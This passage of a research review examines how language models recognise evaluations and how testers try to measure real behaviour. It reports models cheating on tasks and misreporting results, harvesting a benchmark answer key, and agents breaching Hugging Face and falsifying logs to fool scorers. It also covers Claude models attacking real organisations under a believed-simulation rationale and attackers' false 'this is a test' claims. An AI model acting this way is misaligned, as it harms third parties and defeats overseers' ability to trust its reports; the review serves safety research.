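1. A judge model marked the sentences in QwQ's chains of thought that mentioned a test. The researchers ranked neurons by how differently they behaved in those sentences and in the rest of the same chains.
2. They fixed the activity of the top-ranked neurons at its average for sentences that did not mention a test, and had the model answer new prompts.
3. They repeated this while leaving the push toward refusal unchanged. If Δ is the change that step 2 makes to o, and r is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, they used o + Δ − (Δ · r) r.

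In the two-entry example, the last step would turn (2, 3) into (0, 3), which removes the signal for a test and keeps the push toward refusal.

Holding 5,000 neurons at fixed values nearly eliminated remarks about testing. Across the main combinations of model and benchmark, the rate of such remarks ranged from 12.6 to 51.8 percent before the intervention and was at most 1.4 percent after it. Fixing randomly chosen neurons had little effect. A probe for unstated awareness also gave lower scores, even on identical text, so the intervention did more than stop the model from using certain words.

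Refusals also fell, but the disappearance of the remarks was not the main cause. The researchers looked at questions from SorryBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, on which QwQ mentioned no test with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered its refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 percent. Since there were no remarks to remove, the drop must have had another cause. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, fixing only 1,000 neurons made the remarks much rarer but left refusals about the same.

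The researchers then divided the total fall in refusals on SorryBench among three causes. The ranges cover different numbers of neurons.

| Cause | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Remarks about testing disappeared | 4–10% |
| The neurons pushed less toward refusal | 48–57% |
| Weaker unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The share for missing remarks is an upper limit, and its uncertainty range includes zero, which agrees with Knecht and colleagues' finding that the remarks have little influence. The share in the last row is an upper limit on the role of unstated awareness, because other internal changes may account for some of it.

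About half of the effect therefore came from neurons that were active when the model mentioned a test and that also made it more likely to refuse. Recognizing a test may lead to refusal through these neurons, in which case their effect on refusal is part of how awareness works. Or the neurons may respond to suspicious requests in general, making the model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse. The experiment can measure the neurons' effect on refusal but can't show which explanation is right. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may select neurons with several functions.

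A fall in safe behavior after steering is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Feng and colleagues also tried an ordinary steering direction on QwQ, and on AgentHarm it reduced refusals while only weakly reducing remarks about testing. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may include a similar direct effect of steering on behavior. To rule this out, a tester would have to suppress awareness of testing while keeping refusal and other forms of caution intact, then check whether misconduct still increased.

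Overlap with refusal cannot explain all of the steering results. Two interventions meant to reduce awareness had opposite effects on the same model, QwQ-32B. Feng and colleagues' intervention made it refuse less, whereas Abdelnabi and Salem's made it comply with fewer harmful tasks. The two methods captured different things. Abdelnabi and Salem built their direction from requests about real and invented organizations, which may have tied it to the idea that a task was hypothetical.

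Feng and colleagues also compared three stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. On two sets of harmful requests, it mentioned testing about equally often after the first two stages and substantially more often after the last. There were also more neurons that strongly distinguished remarks about testing from other text. Since Heidari and colleagues' probes worked even on Olmo's base versions, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the model more likely to bring the subject up.

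The rise resembles what Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw in o3. Like them, Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learns to anticipate its grader, but they do not claim that the neurons caused the rise.

### Less careful in tests than in real use

Steering and edited text show what a model does after an artificial change. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) instead compared tests with real use. It studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. The test measured whether agents respected warnings. For comparison, the researchers looked for similar decisions in anonymized records from the coding agent Codex.

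All six models had lower success rates in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. If awareness had made the models more careful, they should have done better in the test.

The models' behavior seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they noticed it. The table gives Infobae's figures for the test runs.

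| Aim the model inferred | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting hostile instructions (opposite) | 22.8% |
| All test runs | 46.1% |

The wrong guess is understandable because developers also test whether agents resist prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a file or web page for the agent to read. A good agent ignores such instructions, so it will also ignore a genuine warning that it mistakes for one. A model that reasons this way is trying to pass a different safety test from the one it was given. The models that most often misstated the test's aim also had the largest gaps between their behavior in the test and in real use.

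These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behavior, because a badly written warning could lead a model both to suspect an injection and to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Saying that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect on success. Success changed substantially when they named an aim, rising if the aim was correct and falling if it was incorrect.

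The models already suspected an evaluation in most test runs, so a sentence confirming it gave them little new information. The same sentence might have a larger effect on a model that had suspected nothing. Correctly telling a model that a test measures respect for warnings also in effect instructs it to respect them, and the model might follow that instruction just as well without caring about its score.

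The comparison with real use is also approximate, as the researchers acknowledge. A planted warning may be less clear than a real one, or may appear at a stranger point in the task. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this kind of problem a mismatch between evaluation and deployment. In its example, a model designs security for a simulated company it believes is real, but behaves differently when a developer later uses it in an actual cybersecurity role. Such a mismatch could explain part of OpenAI's gap, and that part would remain even if the models never suspected a test.

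The test still gave OpenAI some indication of which models were more careful, since models that did better in it also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. If the gap between test and real use were the same for every model, the ranking would not change. But gaps as different as 10.2 and 37.4 points could reverse it. If the model with the larger gap succeeded 20 points more often in real use, it would still score 7.2 points lower in the test. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them will ignore a warning, and the comparison is less reliable when two models have similar scores.

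### The aim a model has in mind

Recognizing a test could make a model more or less likely to refuse a harmful request, depending on what it infers the grader wants. The model would be expected to refuse if the test appears to measure safety, but to comply if it appears to measure how well the model follows instructions. This could explain several of the conflicting results.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 ICML paper, sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested in its answers to prompts from Fortress. Some remarks said the user was testing the model's ability to follow instructions, and others said the user was testing its boundaries. In every steering condition tried, the model complied more often when it described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries, by 24 to 46 percentage points.

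A single rate of stated awareness can hide a difference this large. Suppose half of a model's remarks describe a test of ability and raise compliance by 15 percentage points, while the other half describe a test of safety and lower it by 15. The average effect is zero, although every remark changes the model's behavior. Such canceling may partly explain the small averages that Knecht and colleagues found. The sentences they inserted about testing were also general enough to suit all four sets of questions, and gave a model little information about what the grader wanted.

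The 24-to-46-point gap could also arise if milder requests both seem more like tests of ability and are easier to accept. In that case, the remark would reflect the request without affecting the answer. OpenAI's experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers chose which aim to tell the model.

A model can learn what graders want and then apply it where it shouldn't. In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on its worst training tasks, many of them flawed or impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model often cheated on graded tasks but behaved like the ordinary version elsewhere, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things by stating that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

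Signs of a test made Hacker Opus behave much worse, because its training had taught it that graded tasks reward doing whatever produces a high score. A model can therefore connect grading with misconduct as easily as with caution, depending on its training. Anthropic built Hacker Opus to study this problem, so its behavior does not show how ordinary models behave.

Learning about tests can also raise a model's safety scores. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents that described how researchers design evaluations. Heidari and colleagues report that the models then did better on safety benchmarks without stating any awareness of being tested. The models may have learned to recognize tests, or they may have learned which answers testers consider safe, and either would raise the scores.

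### A notice that changed Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 may be the first released model that cheats much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran it in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The table shows how often the models took the shortcut.

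| Model | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The request and the shortcut stayed the same, so the notice probably caused Fable 5.2's change in behavior. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in more than half of the runs with or without the notice. Without it, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, still less often than Fable 5.1. But if Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of those runs, that figure may understate how often it would cheat when it suspected nothing.

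Because the notice also stated that the benchmark measured behavior, a model could reasonably conclude that the tester was watching for shortcuts. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation has no significant effect. A fairer comparison would add a notice that described a test of programming speed. If shortcuts stayed at 34 percent or rose, the stated aim would explain the original drop, and if they fell to 7 percent again, any mention of a test would be enough to cause it.

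peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one environment, which peralice describes as obvious and unlike ordinary tasks. peralice also chose this notice because it had seemed the most revealing of several changes tried on earlier models. peralice changed the post's original title, which called the model paranoid, after becoming less sure that this was true.

Other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 had become better at recognizing traps without becoming more honest in general. On a set of environments designed to catch cheating, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs on average, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Nearly all of its cheating occurred in two environments. In some of those runs, its description of the solution gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid a real difference in what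 the program did. At first peralice thought these cases were errors by the automatic grader.

peralice then gave the model an ordinary programming task from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark. The task had exploitable flaws, but nobody had designed it as a trap, and peralice had raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 cheated by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed and by tailoring its code to the test data. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that it mainly differs in avoiding shortcuts that look like bait.

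## Incidents in which a model treated its task as a test

In peralice's experiment, a notice about testing made Claude Fable 5.2 more careful. But in several incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, models treated their tasks as tests, sometimes wrongly, and went well beyond what the testers intended. These incidents show that a model can recognize a test and still behave badly, but they were not controlled experiments, so they cannot show how much treating the task as a test contributed to the behavior.

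### Looking for the answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had obtained the answer key for two of them in a setup where several copies worked together. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model began with ordinary searches and in one case processed about 30 million tokens. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred from the question's oddly specific wording that it might come from a test. It went through known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp and found the protected answers. It checked one answer with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

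The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions, but technical obstacles stopped it. In four cases, the search for the benchmark completely replaced the search for the answer, and the model never gave a usable answer. At one point it considered that the question might be unanswerable and meant to test whether an AI would admit that it couldn't answer. If it had settled on that idea, the obvious response would have been to stop searching and say so.

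The effect on the benchmark score was tiny. The changelog in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026) reports that an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run. These must include other shortcuts, since the model got the answer key for only two questions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

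Anthropic did not count the behavior as a safety failure because it had placed no limits on the model's search. That seems fair, as the model broke no stated rule. But recognizing the test gave the model another way to get the answer and did not make it more cautious. Anthropic acknowledges that the behavior raises concerns about how far a model might go to finish a task.

### The Hugging Face breach

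In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorized message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

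The agents recognized that they were in a test and reasoned at length about its scoring. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for a way around this check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI describes this as a failed attempt at metagaming, the kind of reasoning about graders that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied in o3.

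To find out why agents attacked Hugging Face, METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
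| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. METR therefore judges that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. The two motives are hard to separate because records of earlier attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for its analysis, so the 60 percent figure is a rough estimate.

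METR checked a sample of transcripts for whether the agents thought the attack on Hugging Face was part of the exercise. Agents often acknowledged that it was outside their task, and none concluded that it was intended. Some had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few refused. METR describes one that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

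Agents also looked for ways to falsify their records because they believed a scorer would read them. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small trials of the technique. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. But a model that tries to fool a grader can also mislead investigators, who depend on the same records.

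Recognizing the test only partly explains the breach. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also influenced one another. One hesitated over whether an attack was authorized, then went ahead when another posted "GO". OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a test it built afterward, adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The breach is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would behave this way in ordinary use.

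### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models' task was to retrieve a flag from another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments.

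| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually recognized that they were real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that they might be real, then decided they were simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Assumed they were simulated, then recognized that they were real | Stopped |

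Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When it could not reach the intended target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In two of the four runs, it recognized that the company was real but reasoned that it must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python packages. Early in the run, it noted that if it was on the real internet, this would be a real attack and wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging. The software was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.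 It assumed the automated scanners were scripted characters in the exercise.

The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the application had no connection to its task, concluded that it was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. The research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic notes that this is consistent with newer models responding better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

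All six runs took place without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to released models, which it expects would have blocked the attacks.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own account

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been given false information. It later took a harsher view, especially of Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing that it was. Its chain of thought may therefore have been a justification for continuing rather than a record of what it had recognized.

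*Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, from the Italian site noze, reports that Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that the outputs came from real systems in 79 percent of cases. During the incident, the model recognized them as real in 1 percent of its actions and attributed them to the simulation in 72 percent.

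Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies did not have the context in which the prompt described a simulation. Inconclusive signs can still add up, as they do across the turns of a conversation. If such a prompt leads a model to start with a probability of only 1 in 1,000 that its surroundings are real, and it then finds independent signs that are each four times as likely on a real system as in a simulation, the probability rises to about 0.4 percent after one sign and 51 percent after five. The actual evidence was less clear-cut, because a good simulation imitates many features of real systems, but Mythos 5 never reconsidered its conclusion.

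A model also does not need to be sure that a system is real before it stops. Let p be the probability that the system is real, L the harm of attacking a real system and G the benefit of completing a simulated exercise. Continuing is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the model should stop once p, the probability that the system is real, exceeds about 1 percent. In the example, that happens at the second sign, long before the model would consider the system more likely real than simulated. This supports Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 went too far whatever it believed about its environment. But a model this cautious would also abandon many realistic simulations, so testers would learn less about what it can do.

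### False claims that a task is a test

An attacker can deliberately mislead a model, as Anthropic did by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, so it is unclear how much the false claim contributed.

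The operators' story differed from the one in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Companies often hire security professionals to attack their real systems and report the weaknesses. This work is legitimate because the owner has given permission, whereas an attack in a simulation is harmless because no real system is involved. A model that is merely being evaluated has neither excuse for attacking an outsider, as the Hugging Face breach shows. "This is a test" can mean authorized security work, a simulation, or an evaluation, and the model usually cannot verify any of these from the conversation.

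If a model helps more readily when someone mentions a test, attackers have a reason to mention one. If it distrusts all such claims, it fails professionals who have permission and researchers who need to measure its abilities before deciding what safeguards it requires. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help attacking a system and all say they have permission, but only 950 do. A model that believes the claim helps all 50 attackers, and one that rejects it refuses all 950 honest testers. The claim doesn't help the model tell the two groups apart, because anyone can easily make it.

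Evidence that is harder to fake can improve on both options. If the provider asks for proof that the user controls the target, and 90 percent of the honest testers but only 2 percent of the attackers can provide it, the model can help 855 honest testers and one attacker. The proof must cover the exact systems involved, because a company's name was not enough to keep Opus 4.7 away from the wrong one.

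Clear limits can also help. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were part of the exercise. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had identified it as off limits, so testers also need controls that block access to everything outside the exercise.

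## How testers try to see the behavior of real use

Blocking outside access makes a test safer to run, but no better at predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use. Testers can improve the prediction by building the test from real use. In 2025, OpenAI introduced production evaluations, which start from people's past conversations with its models instead of invented scenarios. In 2026, it used the same kind of data to forecast how an unreleased model would behave.

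### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe the method, called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
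4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and have a grader model count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

If the new model misleads the user in 30 of 200,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is 15 cases per 100,000. If the rate after release is 10 per 100,000, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.5.

The researchers used three methods to measure how often GPT-5.2 recognized a test. They had separate copies of the model classify finished transcripts as tests or real use, look for reasoning about being in an alignment test, and look for metagaming, which is reasoning about graders and oversight.

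| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

At these rates, the model's yes-or-no classifications would have an AUROC of 0.97 for distinguishing the scheming tests from real use and 0.50 for distinguishing simulations from real use. The model mostly recognized the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

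This was the easiest case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had written. Before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect the difference. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 could often identify turns it had not written.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests. Those tests also use real prompts, but ones chosen because they had caused misbehavior before. Using real prompts is therefore not enough for a good forecast unless they represent ordinary use.

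Williams and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast rates of misbehavior about as well overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was better for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, because many of the rates barely changed. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was better for 8 of those.

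The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they have since tried to fix those differences. They report that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

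Replaying conversations is a poor way to find rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing a case. Testers still need scenarios designed to provoke such failures, although a model can recognize those scenarios more easily than replayed conversations.

Outside researchers cannot replay a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

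### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, which makes its work much harder to replay. The original files and websites may have changed since the first session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

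- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

The realism test had GPT-5.4 compare a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

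But the model under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. The record of the original session also helps least when the new model takes a very different path, because the simulator then has to invent more of the response. The simulation may therefore be least convincing when the new model misbehaves in a way that no earlier model did.

In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, even when the task comes from real use. Newer models are better at detecting such inconsistencies, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next.

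### Handling runs in which the model mentions a test

Past conversations also reveal little about situations that models have not yet faced. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore invented scenarios for *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed three Claude models and GPT-5 in the role of research assistants at a leading AI company and tested whether the models would sabotage safety research.

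The researchers built on Petri, a program in which an evaluator model plays the user and writes the tools' responses. Petri often produced implausibly convenient tools and obviously fake responses, so the researchers added a detailed imitation of Claude Code. They checked its realism with tasks taken from their own use of Claude Code. When shown a real session and a simulated one, the best Claude model identified the simulation 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

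The models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but it does not necessarily make a test misleading, because a model given the same task in real use might also suspect a test.

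When a model mentions being tested, the evaluator can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. One run may then have several branches, and the rate of test awareness depends on how the researchers count them. Suppose a model mentions a test in the first three of four branches but not in the last:

| Method of counting | Result for this run |
|---|---|
| Last branch only | No mention of a test |
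| Any branch | Mention of a test |
| Average over branches | 75% |

Souly and colleagues report the three measures separately. The last branch shows whether the evaluator found a version of the scenario in which the model did not mention a test, but the model may still have suspected one. Aranguri's results for Kimi K2.5 suggest that chance largely determines whether a model voices its suspicion in a particular run, so repeated attempts may select a branch in which the model happened not to voice it.

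Across the scenarios, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 percent of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, which gave them fewer opportunities to sabotage it. A model that sabotaged research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it could also have passed these tests.

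### Steering a model to act as if deployed

When a tester cannot make a scenario convincing, steering may help by suppressing the model's awareness of the test without changing the scenario. The result is hard to check, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real.

Hua and colleagues got around this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They deliberately gave a model a habit that it showed mainly in tests, so they knew what steering should remove. The habit was writing type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The experiment had three steps:

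1. The researchers trained the model on documents that described it as writing type hints in tests but not in real use. The documents also described it as recognizing that a certain cue always meant a test.
2. They trained it to write type hints in test settings by expert iteration, in which a model learns from its own most successful answers.
3. They steered the trained model with a vector that they had built from the original model, before either kind of training.

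After training, the model wrote type hints more often in tests than in real use. Steering made it act as it did in real use, even when the cue was present. The original model's representation of testing could therefore still help control a habit the model learned later. This suggests that a developer could build the vector from an early version of a model, before further training teaches the model to react to tests.

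A planted habit is a good way to check whether steering can work at all, but it is a limited substitute for a habit that arises in ordinary training. Type hints have little to do with caution or refusal, so a change in them is easier to interpret than a change in refusals, which steering can affect directly. But the cue in the experiment always meant a test, while a model outside the experiment has to combine many uncertain clues to recognize one.

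In a less artificial case, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut much less often when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agents' behavior. A tester with access to the model's hidden states could keep that mention in the prompt, steer the model away from test awareness, and see whether it took the shortcut as often as it did without the mention. If it took the shortcut much more often than that, the steering would probably have changed something besides the model's awareness of the mention.

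### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Another method measures how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader wants, without trying to hide the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this dependence reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

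Ordinary tests often cannot detect reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves the same as one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore made the grader's approval conflict with the intended goal.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to write repeated operations in Python, while the developer preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers put this information in training documents because a model may distrust a claim about its grader in a prompt.

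If f is one style and ¬f the other, G the grader and D the developer, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Some invented results show how to read it:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when the developer prefers them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 85% | 25% | 60 points |
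| Follows the developer | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Follows its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

A single copy of the model would not be enough. If it wrote more comprehensions after learning that graders reward them, testers couldn't tell whether it had inferred that users want them too or whether the documents had just made comprehensions more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during that stage, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed near zero. The researchers then replaced the coding styles with a choice between admitting failure and completing the task by breaking a promise. The early version's honesty depended little on what it believed the grader rewarded, but the late version's depended on it heavily.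 A second honesty test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

The researchers tested the measure on models with known tendencies. The grader gap was 86 points for one version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Since even the unmodified model had a substantial gap, the measure is easier to interpret as a comparison between models than as an absolute score.

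A large gap suggests that good behavior in tests may depend on the grader, but testers cannot use it to predict how often the model will misbehave in real use. The o3 results come from versions that had not received safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The method also requires fine-tuning, which outside testers often cannot do on closed models.

### Evidence from outside the tests

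*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing more scenarios on real internal transcripts, but it also intends to keep evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use.

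Anthropic also acknowledges a related weakness in monitoring, since a model may understand how people monitor it better than they realize. A post on Redwood Research's blog agrees with Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that the model probably had no dangerous unknown tendencies, but says the experimental evidence that it could not evade monitoring is fairly weak.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that could work alone for long periods, after staff observed unwanted behavior that existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from these failures and found that improving the model's results on them also made its behavior safer in use. It also replayed some of the original situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The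 replays were imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same action again.

By December, OpenAI described three complementary sources of evidence:

| Method | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing models on known problems | Models may recognize the tests |
| Monitoring during training and use | Finding problems in real work | Monitors may miss misbehavior, and rare failures take a long time to appear |
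| Auditing by AI agents | Searching for rare or dangerous failures | Depends on which situations the auditors try |

The auditing agents change tasks and environments in response to what a model does. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new test for it.

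OpenAI has also started to directly track how models' behavior differs between tests and real use, after Hsu and Arnesen found that six models respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real work. The comparison can show whether a test overestimates or underestimates misconduct, but only for situations that already occur often enough in real use.
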